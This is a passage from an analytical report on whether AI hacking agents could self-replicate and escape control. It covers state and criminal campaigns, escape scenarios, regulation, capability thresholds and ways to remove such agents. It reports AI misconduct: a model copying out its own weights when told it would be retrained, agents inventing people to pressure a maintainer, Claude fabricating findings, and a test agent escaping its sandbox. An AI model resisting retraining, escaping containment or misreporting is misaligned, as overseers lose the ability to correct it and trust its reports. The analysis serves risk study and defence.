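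Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using these agents before fully testing them. They also warn governments against giving agents to proxies (outside groups that let a government deny involvement), which may lack the discipline or technical oversight to contain the agents. The HACCA report raises a similar concern about contractors. Members of APT41, a Chinese contractor group with links to the state, also attacked video game companies for their own profit.

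In the best-documented state operation so far, people stayed much more involved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

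Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Dropping these approvals would have saved the group little time, and it had good reason to keep them because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. An agent out of contact with the group would have acted on these errors uncorrected. The group also depended on a model that ran on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them.

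State-linked groups have since automated more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently linked to Russia, whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt any that was detected. A person stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. This is some of the upkeep an agent without an operator would need to do, but people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that Google also found a China-linked group building its own automated attack tool, probably for spying.

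None of these accounts describes a state releasing an agent that it could not contact. The dead hand is a prediction based on states' incentives, some of which weigh against it. The HACCA report predicts that fear of escalation will restrain states, and a government that fears escalation would presumably want to be able to call off an attack.

### Criminals

Extortionists also have a strong reason to keep control, because they have to negotiate, collect the ransom and convince victims that paying will get their data back. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes how the Aur0ra gang used agents to move through victims' networks and collect passwords, sometimes gaining administrator access to the whole network. People did the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware.

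Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) describes an attack that encrypted 37 machines at a group of British schools in September 2026. The security firm Bitdefender examined the timing of the commands. When a command failed, a new version usually followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries, and it expects such attacks to become more common in 2027.

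The agent in the JadePuffer attack of late June 2026 had more freedom. It stole passwords, moved between machines and encrypted 1,342 configuration items. The security firm Sysdig called it the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had run from end to end, according to The Next Web (2026). Sysdig later clarified that a person had organised the attack (ITPro, *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*). The agent also did not carry out every step, according to CyberScoop.

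JadePuffer's agent never saved the decryption key, so paying the ransom could not have brought the data back. This permanent damage doesn't mean the attacker had lost control of the agent, because someone who can switch an agent off at any moment may still be unable to undo what it has done.

Control matters less to criminals who don't have to negotiate with anyone. They can make money by using victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which earns digital coins in exchange for processing power. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent instructed to do this. It could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, install mining software and reinfect systems it had already compromised. It used other people's AI models, which it found exposed online or reached with stolen keys. The victims paid for its reasoning,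 and the operators needed no accounts of their own that a provider could ban.

Symantec's researchers captured the agent's instructions with a decoy AI service. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so the capture shows what the operators designed but not how well the agent worked. There is better evidence that stolen AI access is useful to criminals. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another of the group's operations, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

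The HACCA report argues that an agent able to steal or mine its own funds could keep a criminal operation going for a long time. The agent Symantec found falls short, because its mining was meant to pay its operators and the owners of the AI services could cut it off. A later version that could spend its earnings on servers and run its own model there would need nothing further from its operators and could carry on after their arrest. As long as money kept arriving, they might not notice that it had stopped obeying orders. They could then lose control through neglect, much as Conficker's makers seem to have abandoned their worm.

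Inexperience could have the same effect, because someone who couldn't have built a hacking agent may also not know how to stop one. ETV Bharat reports that the FBI warned in November 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source program that automates several stages of an intrusion. Criminals had used it since at least August, and it lets people with minimal technical skill attack several organisations at once.

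### Developers

A developer could lose an agent without deciding to release it. Intelligence agencies and security companies both have reasons to build and test hacking agents. The HACCA report describes a hypothetical accident at an American intelligence agency in 2029. The agency wants an agent that can stay hidden in a network for months without contacting anyone. It tests a prototype in a closed environment with simulated defences, and gives the agent its own weights so that it can try to set up backup copies within that environment.

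The agent passes the test, then finds a flaw in the software that encloses the test environment and escapes into the agency's classified network. An engineer notices strange logs hours later. Staff spend weeks removing copies of the agent, and eventually the alerts stop. Months later, an unknown attacker begins breaking into cloud companies around the world, and the agency's analysts recognize its methods.

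The test creates much of the danger. To learn whether the agent could keep running without human help, the developers gave it weights to copy and defences to get past. They could have replaced the weights with a harmless file, but they would not have learned whether the copies worked.

The scenario leaves out how the agent got from the classified network to the public internet, which might be the hardest step. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did get from a test onto the real internet, but as far as is known, they didn't take their weights with them.

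Developers can also lose control of a tool by publishing it. Criminals and state-backed hackers have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network defences, and Google has found several groups using open-source AI testing tools in real break-ins. A developer who finds a dangerous fault in a published tool can fix the official version but can't recall copies already downloaded. Dubber and Lazar want researchers to assess the risks before publishing weights or code for this kind of work, and to consider sharing them only with trusted groups.

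### Three ways to lose control

The HACCA report describes three ways an operator could lose control of an agent: misalignment, takeover by an adversary, and failures among many agents.

A misaligned agent pursues a goal other than its operator's. In the report's example, an agent meant to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. The cause might be a design flaw or an unintended goal the agent acquired in training. In severe cases, the agent might deceive its operators or resist shutdown.

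There is some experimental evidence for this. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its own weights (copied them out) in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But by the end of 2025, UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Models seem to try to copy themselves in particular circumstances, and Air and colleagues think current models may have no lasting motive to do so.

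An adversary could take over an agent by manipulating what it reads, what it remembers or the messages between its copies. An enemy state might seize the command channel and turn the agent against its operator's computers. That wouldn't be uncontrolled spread, because the enemy could still direct the agent. The spread would become uncontrolled if the sabotage left nobody able to command the agent, which the HACCA report also considers possible.

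Agents can fail collectively even if each one works as designed. The HACCA report compares such failures to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Several agents attacking overlapping networks might cause outages across allied countries that none of their operators wanted. If the agents belonged to different operators, no single operator could stop them all.

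In all three cases the operator wanted to keep control. An operator could also deliberately give it up by building an agent that accepts no orders after release. Air and colleagues discuss deliberately released AI worms separately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. They warn that there would be "no single off switch" for a population of rogue agents, but someone could also deliberately build a worm without one.

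Deliberate release is also easier, because a criminal can pick an open-weight model that can run on the available machines. An advanced model acting on its own initiative would first have to steal or recreate its weights and find hardware powerful enough to run them.

### How official definitions treat a deliberate release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, lists cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. It defines loss of control only by outcome, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. An unstoppable agent that a criminal built on purpose would fit this definition, but it would not be a malfunction, because it would be working as its maker intended.

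The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risks of both cyber offence and loss of control. Cyber offence includes making large attacks easier for malicious people. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists self-replication as a possible source. The two categories can overlap, so a company could assess the criminal's agent under both.

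California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers this kind of agent most directly. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that their models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law applies to several kinds of incident, including:

- a model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
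- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack clause doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the attack. It would cover a criminal's agent that acts without human direction, but might not have covered the 2025 espionage campaign even if the damage had been large enough, because people approved the main steps. The evasion clause fits the criminal's agent less well, because a model hardly evades a user's control when the user has deliberately given it up.

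SB 53 has large gaps, however. It excludes risks from lawful activity by the US federal government, which could exempt an American military agent. It also applies only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three continents in Palisade's experiment, is very probably below that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights would reach the threshold only after about 600 trillion tokens. Developers have typically reported using tens of trillions.

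### Two questions and five cases

It helps to ask separately whether a person intended the harm and whether anyone can still stop the agent, rather than choose between "misuse" and "loss of control". The table sorts five cases, two of them real, by the answers.

| | Someone can still stop it | Nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intended this harm** | The 2025 espionage campaign | A criminal's agent, built without an off switch, that outlasts every attempt to remove it |
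| **Nobody intended this harm** | The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | The HACCA report's escaped test agent; a military agent that spreads into hospitals and can't be recalled |

The military agent is the hardest to classify because its operators intended an attack, but not on hospitals. If the question were whether anyone intended an attack at all, this agent would move up a row, next to the criminal's agent.

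A case can also change columns. The extortion gang's agent from the earlier example would have moved to the right-hand column if the gang had left out the hourly check and the replicas had survived the clean-up. An agent can move back to the left-hand column if defenders find a way to remove it.

A criminal's agent therefore doesn't belong in the right-hand column just because its maker left out an off switch. "Anyone" includes the police, internet providers and the owners of infected machines, who may be able to stop an agent that its maker can't.

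### The argument over a deliberate release

Such a release is arguably misuse because a person chose it. Someone who deliberately starts a fire that nobody can put out has still committed arson. Leaving out the agent's off switch makes the choice worse. Calling the result loss of control might help the person who released the agent to blame the machine. It could also draw attention away from preventing such people from getting the tools.

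The case for calling this loss of control is that the person's intention may explain less and less of what happens after release. Unlike a fire, an adaptive agent can switch to another target when the first is well defended. Six months after release, it might be exploiting flaws that nobody knew about when it was built, in organisations its maker had never heard of. Arresting the maker would not end the attacks, and nobody could negotiate with the agent or order it to stop. A hospital under attack would face the same problem whether someone had released the agent deliberately or it had escaped from a laboratory.

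One objection is that this makes loss of control too broad a category, since it would also cover the years when the Conficker worm had no owner and did little harm. But losing the owner would matter more with an agent that has a standing goal, because the agent could go on causing damage.

Both labels seem right, because misuse describes how the harm began and loss of control describes what anyone can still do about it. A criminal misuses the agent by releasing it, and control is lost later if the last practical way of stopping it fails. The labels conflict only in schemes that put each case under one heading, as the International AI Safety Report does with malicious use and malfunctions.

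### Safeguards and liability

Calling a release misuse or loss of control affects which safeguards people choose. A developer worried about misuse will screen customers, train its models to refuse harmful requests and ban accounts. One worried about loss of control will isolate its tests, monitor its agents and try to train out unwanted goals.

Neither set of measures does much about a criminal with an open-weight model. Help Net Security points out that controls on commercial AI platforms can't stop a worm that runs its model on hijacked machines. Alignment training doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent can be aligned with a criminal and faithfully follow their instructions. Even a well-designed off switch helps only if the operator wants one, which is more likely of a cautious government than a reckless gang. That leaves measures that work whatever the operator intended, such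 as limiting who can obtain the most dangerous models, fixing vulnerable computers and finding ways to remove an agent.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report based on a small survey, finds an initial case for AI companies to test whether their models could enable such worms. But the experts surveyed disagreed about which policies on releasing models and adding safeguards would best reduce the risk.

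Liability also depends partly on intent. A person who released an agent on purpose could not easily escape conviction by arguing that it went further than planned. Morris tried a similar argument and lost. After an accidental escape, prosecutors might find that nobody meant to break into anything, and the victims might have to sue the developer for negligence instead. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against large developers, but those fines don't compensate victims.

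If a state released the agent, victims might never learn who to blame. In the HACCA report's scenario, Western researchers assume the escaped American agent belongs to the Chinese military until Chinese companies also report attacks. The American analysts know it isn't Chinese but can't tell the public.

### Do developers still track replication?

The leading AI companies have written frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Autonomous replication used to have a prominent place in them. Air and colleagues traced what had happened to it by May 2026:

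- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication as a capability that would trigger a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3. The 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved it from the tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

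There is a reasonable case for the change, since copying alone is poor evidence of danger and OpenAI still rates hacking ability separately.

In Palisade's results, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4 almost entirely at installing a working copy, so a framework that measured only success at breaking in would not have shown that the newer model was far more capable of spreading a worm.

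Whether a company treats replication as misuse or loss of control can also affect whether it keeps tracking replication. Evidence that models rarely try to copy themselves doesn't address the risk that a criminal will tell a model to replicate. A company that regards replication only as a sign that a model might escape by itself may still see that evidence as a good reason to stop tracking it.

Testing has continued outside these frameworks. UK AISI treats self-replication as a possible precursor to AI systems evading human control, and Anthropic published its study of household devices in October 2026. These tests can show that a model has become better at spreading, but unless a framework sets a threshold for replication, the result doesn't commit a company to delaying a release or adding safeguards.

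## How much general ability would the agent need?

A developer setting a threshold for replication would have to decide which abilities an agent needs to spread. If skill at breaking into computers is enough, a system that can do little else could get out of control. But if the agent also has to manage money, recover from surprises and pursue one goal for months, it would need much broader abilities, and calling it narrow would be misleading.

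### Three senses of "narrow"

A system has a narrow purpose if someone has set it to one kind of task. Claude had a narrow purpose when a Chinese state-sponsored group used it for espionage in 2025, even though other customers were using it for office work at the time.

A system has narrow competence if it is good at only one kind of task. A chess program can beat any human player but can't read a newspaper.

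A hacking agent's tools narrow its range of actions, since they let it send commands to computers but not drive a van or repair a power line. It can still do a lot, because people do so much through computers. During hacking exercises, one Mythos 5 agent registered an email account and looked for cryptocurrency, and another invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

The hacking agents in the published experiments are narrow mainly in purpose. They run on general language models such as Claude, Qwen and GLM, and the Toronto group did not retrain its model for hacking. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) comes closer to narrow competence. It describes a model trained to predict the next step in a penetration test, an attack authorised by a system's owner to find its weaknesses. The model was right 83% of the time, while nine general models scored between 42% and 65%. It also chose the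 right set of tools for the step 49% of the time, compared with 14% to 34% for the general models. However, the general models all dated from 2025 or earlier, so the test doesn't show that a specialist would beat the best current ones.

If "narrow" refers to competence, the claim that a narrow hacking agent will be the first to escape control has almost no examples to support it. Defining a narrow system as one that is strong in one field and "weak or untested" in most others hides this problem, because people rarely test hacking agents in unrelated fields such as contract law, so a generally capable agent could count as narrow. If "narrow" refers to purpose, a weaker claim is still defensible, which is that a general model of modest ability, used for hacking, might spread beyond control long before AI can do most human jobs. This is still a substantial claim, but it depends on how little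 general ability the model would need.

### Four levels of spread

The ability an agent needs depends on what it has to do by itself. The table lists four levels, each adding to the one above.

| Level | What it does | Abilities it needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worm | Copies itself by methods its author wrote in advance | None beyond running its code | Real outbreaks since 1988 |
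| Adaptive worm | Works out how to attack each new target | Recognise flaws, write attack code, respond to failed attempts, install software | The Toronto worm, in a laboratory |
| Self-supplying population | Finds computers that can run its model and replaces the copies it loses | Judge hardware, set up inference, keep track of copies and shared resources | Separate parts, in laboratories and criminal operations |
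| Resilient population | Survives for months while companies and governments work together to remove it | Notice what defenders are doing, keep reserves, change methods, hold to a goal | None for an AI agent |

A fixed worm has no intelligence of its own and relies on what its author put into the code, but that author no longer has to be a person. In 2025, UK AISI found that language models could write self-propagating programs, although it did not consider the models themselves a credible replication threat.

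An adaptive worm needs a model with some general ability, but a model that fits on one GPU was enough in the Toronto experiment, with elaborate scaffolding and a network full of flaws. Real attackers have now automated part of the same work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system Google discovered on an attacker's exposed server. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it, all without human involvement. The published account doesn't describe the system copying itself to the sites it attacked. The system also used several models, including some of the most advanced, so it is little evidence of how small a model could do the job.

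There is less evidence for a self-supplying population. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack, apparently the cryptomining agent that Symantec's researchers caught with their decoy. Such an agent can replace a model it loses, but each model's owner can cut the agent off. An agent that relied on stolen accounts would have the same problem. In a case described by Help Net Security, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models, but the credentials stopped working after about a day.

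No AI agent is known to have survived a coordinated response for months, but the Conficker worm survived one for years, with no intelligence, because owners failed to patch their machines. The abilities in the table's last row are therefore the ones an agent would need if defenders closed its ways in. Defenders would probably try harder against an agent that was doing serious damage than they did against a worm that had gone quiet.

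### Operational and offensive abilities

The HACCA report separates offensive abilities from operational ones. Offensive abilities get an agent into well-defended networks and let it move around unnoticed. Operational abilities, which the report's five tactics cover, keep the whole effort running. An agent could be an excellent hacker and still fail because it lost track of which of its copies held which passwords, or let payment lapse on the server they all depended on.

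Some of the operational work looks like running a small company. An agent that needs more computing power might reserve it from a cloud provider, buy graphics cards from shops or sign contracts with small suppliers. To do this, it would have to deal with people, move money and maintain a false identity for months. These are general abilities, and skill at finding software flaws would help with few of them.

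A hacking agent can avoid much of this by stealing what it needs, which is why the second premise, that hacking itself supplies computers, matters so much to the claim. But stealing computing power also creates work, because owners notice the theft. According to Help Net Security, thieves who broke into cloud accounts in 2026 sometimes ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. An agent running on such accounts would have to use each one sparingly or keep finding replacements, and both require planning.

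Hacking skill can substitute for money but not for organisation. An adaptive worm needs little organisation if it finds enough weak targets. A resilient population of agents would need more, mostly operational skills.

### What small models get wrong

The Toronto worm correctly identified a flaw in 82% of its attempts. It failed more often at the next stage, mostly because it wrote malformed commands. Guan and colleagues conclude that imprecise execution limited the worm more than its choice of strategy did.

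Their explanation is that a small model contains less technical knowledge than a large one, but may reason well enough once it has the missing information. Their scaffolding supplied that information when the model needed it, for example the exact form of a command. If they are right, someone who builds an agent can make up for much of a small model's weakness with scaffolding instead of a better model.

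*PentestChain* (2026) also supports this view. It describes a recurring "knowledge-execution gap" in research on AI hacking, in which small and mid-sized models often correctly describe an attack but fail to carry it out with their tools. The models recover much of the lost performance if the tools accept only commands in a fixed format.

The malformed commands in the Toronto experiment also included cases where the agent completed one stage of an attack and then failed to use the result in the next. Guan and colleagues don't give a separate figure for these cases, so it's unclear how much of the problem was spelling and how much was difficulty following a plan from one step to the next.

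*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by four models on a machine with several vulnerable services. Every model that got in did so at about the same speed, with its first success after four to six rounds of action. But the one open-weight model, an older Qwen model with 14 billion weights, declared the attack finished too early in 52 runs, usually after exploiting only one or two services. It was skilled enough to break in but poor at sticking to the whole task.

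Anthropic's researchers found something similar when they tested replication. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that models with up to 30 billion weights can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The researchers also let models ask a larger model for help, but according to Tom's Hardware, the open-weight models that had failed to finish alone could not make meaningful use of this option. This may be because a model has to recognise that it's stuck and describe the problem to ask a useful question, and a model that has lost track of its task can do neither.

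### Is joining steps a hacking skill?

Anthropic's test is the best evidence that joining steps is a general ability, because the small models failed it even though it involved hardly any hacking.

Palisade's results support the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-122B usually broke in, but the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, found the model files in only 26% of the runs that Qwen didn't refuse. Air and colleagues report that the success rate dropped more at this handover than at any other step. Passing on the location of files is something any coding assistant has to do, not a hacking skill.

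On the other hand, the results in *Pen-Strategist* suggest that developers can train a model specifically for part of the job. Choosing the next step in an attack takes knowledge of how attacks usually go, and a model trained for this task did it better than models with broader abilities.

Joining the steps of an attack probably takes several abilities. Choosing what to attack next is a hacking skill, but the others, such as remembering results, noticing failures and recognising when the job is done, are useful in almost any long task on a computer. AI companies work hard on these general abilities because customers want agents that can write software, so they are improving as part of general progress. This weakens the premise that hacking skill is arriving ahead of general competence. But the abilities are general only within computer work, so an agent can have all of them and still be unable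 to negotiate a contract or judge whether a supplier is lying.

Scaffolding can also join the steps that its author foresaw, but the model has to handle the rest. Even with the Toronto group's ready-made copying tools, the model had to deal with installations that failed because of missing software, refused permissions or a blocked connection.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two generations of PentestGPT, a program that uses a language model for penetration testing, on the same three targets. The older version needs a person's help, and it completed about half of the subtasks on machines that it never fully broke into. The newer version runs by itself on Claude and completed attacks that the older one could not. The researchers also gave the program a record of what it had already explored, to stop it losing earlier discoveries, but that problem never arose in the newer version's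 trials. Both the model and the scaffolding had changed, so the comparison can't show which change caused the improvement.

### What a model's size shows

The Toronto worm's model fits on one GPU, while the only open-weight model to succeed in Anthropic's test had 744 billion weights. Neither size shows how much general ability spreading takes, because a model's size doesn't measure how many subjects it covers. A general model with 9 billion weights can answer questions about cooking, tax and chemistry as a giant one can, but with more mistakes. The Toronto result shows that modest ability is enough on an easy network, but not that the ability can be confined to hacking.

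GLM-5.2's success doesn't show that broad ability is necessary either. GLM-5.2 is presumably better than the small models at hacking, computer administration and most other things, and the experiment can't show which of these advantages mattered. Model size is also an unreliable guide to ability, since the newer Qwen model Palisade tested, with 27 billion weights, produced replicas more often than the older one, with 122 billion.

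A better test would take two copies of the same model, train one heavily on hacking and computer administration until its other abilities faded, and compare how well the two spread. If the specialist did as well as the original, narrow competence would be enough. None of the experiments with self-copying agents made this comparison.

Size does affect where an agent can run. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far more than a cheap household device can hold. One expert told Live Science that it was "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Claude Mythos to self-replicate, because of the resources it would need. If surviving a serious response takes a much larger model, far fewer machines can host a replica, so R falls, and an agent capable enough to survive could have nowhere to run. According to Tom's Hardware, this gap between model size and available hardware is the main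 reason that Anthropic's scenario doesn't apply yet.

### Ten steps in a row

Small errors matter a great deal in a long sequence. Suppose an attack has ten steps, every step must succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the others. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A modest improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap in what the agent can do.

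*PentestEval* (2025) divided an attack into six stages and tested nine language models. Average scores were only about 0.25 for both choosing an attack and writing the exploit. If those scores were probabilities, an agent would get through both stages about 6% of the time. Two fully autonomous systems came close to that estimate, completing 3% and 6% of their attacks, but an automated version of PentestGPT completed 31% on the same tests. Multiplying average scores is therefore a crude way to predict a particular system's performance, and newer systems do better than any of these.

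Retries raise an agent's chance of success. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent can try *k* times, its chance of getting past the step is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of completing ten such steps is that figure raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per try | One try at each step | Up to two tries | Up to five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 73% |
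| 90% | 35% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A single retry at each step makes the 90% agent as good as the 99% agent without retries. Retries help the worst agent even more. An agent that fails half the time has almost no chance of getting through ten steps without retries, but with five tries at each step it succeeds nearly three times in four. This helps explain how the Toronto worm could take over most of its network with a model that failed more often than it succeeded.

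The table assumes that the agent notices every failure. If an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step notices only half of its failures, one retry raises that chance to 94.5%, and its chance of completing the sequence is 57% instead of 90%. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will not retry, so the 14-billion-weight model's habit of stopping early is more serious than its mistakes in typing commands.

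Retries also have to be independent. A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance against every target, in which case five tries would get it into 97% of them. It could also mean that the agent always succeeds against half the targets and never against the rest, in which case five tries would still get it into only 50%. Real agents are probably somewhere in between. In Toronto, different replicas retried the difficult hosts and sometimes succeeded, but the worm's growth slowed as those hosts became a larger share of the ones left.

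Finally, a failed attempt must not ruin the next one. Nobody was monitoring the Toronto network, so a failure only delayed the worm. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert someone who then closes the flaw or disconnects the machine. Suppose 10% of failed attempts lead to this. An agent that succeeds on 44% of its attempts would have an 89% chance of getting in before it is shut out, but one that succeeds on 5% would have only a 34% chance. Retries on such a network can make up for a fairly unreliable agent, but not for a very poor one.

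### The case for a low requirement

An agent trying to spread can choose its targets. It doesn't have to break into a bank if thousands of neglected servers are easier to reach, and most of the flaws it needs may be old ones. Help Net Security describes real attacks with tools that can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. Google's analysts say that these tools "trade stealth for velocity", so they are easier to catch. Speed may matter more than stealth for a worm that can make new copies faster than anyone removes the old ones.

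Copies also work in parallel, and for some purposes only one of them has to succeed. An agent with a 35% chance of completing an attack has an 88% chance of succeeding against at least one of five similar targets. If one copy finds a way past a new defence, it can tell the others, as copies in Anthropic's study passed on notes about setting up inference.

This argument works better for the first break-in than for continued spread. If one attack in a thousand succeeds, an operator with 10,000 targets can expect about ten successes. But for R to exceed 1, each resulting replica must attack more than 1,000 comparable targets before someone removes it.

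A stronger reason to think the requirement might be low is that no single replica has to pursue a goal for months. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each hop took under an hour, and each new copy received the same instructions as the one before. A population could last for a year through a long series of short tasks, with the goal stored in a text file that every replica passes on. The 14-billion-weight model's tendency to stop too early would then matter less, because each replica would have only one small job to finish.

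### The case for a high requirement

A weakness of the same design is that identical copies can all make the same mistake. They might all depend on one website for their weights, or all accept a false instruction to stop. A larger population doesn't protect against this. If there is a 1% chance each day that something disables every copy, the population has only about a 16% chance of lasting 180 days (0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16). To have a better than 80% chance, it would need to reduce the daily risk to about 0.1%.

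That requires some of the population to watch for and respond to shared dangers, for example by finding a second source for the weights before the first disappears. A file of fixed instructions can cover the dangers its author thought of, but defenders would look for others. Recovering from those takes judgment about an unfamiliar situation, which small models have not shown except when repairing faulty installations.

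New information may also be harder to use than it was in the laboratory, where the Toronto group made suitable material available to the worm. Real material is much less reliable. After patches for two widely discussed flaws came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and Help Net Security reported that security researchers had to check each one. An agent looking for a new way in would have to do the same, and every failed test on a real network might reveal the agent.

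The HACCA report describes loss-of-control incidents as unlikely with the first HACCAs, even though these would already match an organised criminal group at hacking. An agent outside human control would have to support itself and stay focused on its own objectives while several parties tried to tamper with it or shut it down. This is a forecast, and it concerns agents with their own goals. A criminal's worm could have a simpler goal, such as mining cryptocurrency, and would need less ability to keep pursuing it.

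The arguments for a low and a high requirement mostly concern different levels of spread. An adaptive worm spreading among neglected machines seems to need only competence at ordinary computer work, some knowledge of hacking, and scaffolding that allows retries. Models that fit on one GPU come close to this, and one in the Toronto experiment arguably had it. The case for a high requirement is stronger for a population that has to survive a determined response, but it rests mainly on reasoning about what such a population would face, because nobody has run the experiment. Even then, the worm itself could have fairly limited general ability if its builder did the difficult planning in advance, by giving it several sources for its weights and several ways to coordinate its copies.

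## Could a spreading agent be removed?

Defenders can stop an agent's growth by bringing R below 1, even if they don't find every copy. Removing the last copies is harder. R = *s* × *f* × *L*, where *s* is the copying rate in the laboratory, *f* is the fraction of that rate the agent achieves in real networks, and *L* is the number of days a replica lasts. Defenders can't change *s*, but they can lower *f* or *L*.

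| Measure | What it lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patch flaws and revoke stolen passwords | *f*, because fewer attacks succeed | An adaptive agent can look for another way in |
| Isolate networks from one another | *f*, because each replica reaches fewer targets | Copies already inside stay there |
| Cut off an account with a commercial model | *L*, for every replica that uses the account | No effect on open-weight models |
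| Reclaim stolen GPUs | *L*, for the replica on the GPU and any weak devices it serves | The owner has to notice the theft |
| Quarantine infected home connections | *L*, and *f* while the quarantine lasts | The internet provider has to recognise the infection |
| Seize servers | *L*, if the replicas depend on those servers | No effect on replicas that carry their own model and instructions |

The effects multiply, so if R starts at 5, halving *f* reduces it to 2.5, and halving *L* as well reduces it to 1.25. The population still grows at that level. Halving either term again would reduce R to about 0.6.

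Patching is the standard remedy, but it's slow. The HACCA report cites industry figures that organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and that attackers began using newly published flaws after five days on average. If owners patch vulnerable machines at that rate, only about 6% are patched by the fifth day. If an agent relied on a single flaw and had an R of 1.5, the number of copies would stop growing after about 32 days, when a third of the machines were patched. With an R of 5, that would take about 128 days, when 80% were patched.

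Quarantine works faster on home devices, where the provider restricts an infected customer's connection until the customer has dealt with the problem. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. At a constant rate of removal, those figures imply that an infection lasted 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without it. *L* therefore fell by almost half, which would stop an agent with an R below about 1.9 but only slow down one with a higher R. Mirai was unusually easy to remove, because restarting a device erased it. An agent that survived a restart would probably last longer, with or without quarantine.

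Removal would be a bigger problem for Anthropic's 15-box design. If each box stayed infected for 5.5 days, a group of 15 would lose about eight in the 71 hours it needs, at best, to set up a new copy, and it would have to replace all eight to finish. Even without quarantine, it would lose about four in that time.

### Is computing power a leash?

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Lee says an ordinary botnet costs its operator very little to keep, whereas an AI botnet has to run a model, which he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that supplies the model can monitor the activity and cut it off. Attackers can avoid this by using an open-weight model, but then they have to pay for computing power.

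His argument is well supported for commercial models, but the provider has to recognise the activity first, and Anthropic took roughly ten days to deal with the 2025 espionage campaign. The agents in *Personality Self-Replicators* copy only a few small text files, so they could spread widely in that time. Attackers can also switch to open models, and Sabin reports that Anthropic saw several do so after Claude's safeguards got in their way.

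The argument is weaker for open-weight models, partly because computing power is cheap for organised criminals. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of Kimwolf's size would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s at $1 to $8 an hour each would cost a gang roughly $1,000 to $8,000 a day.

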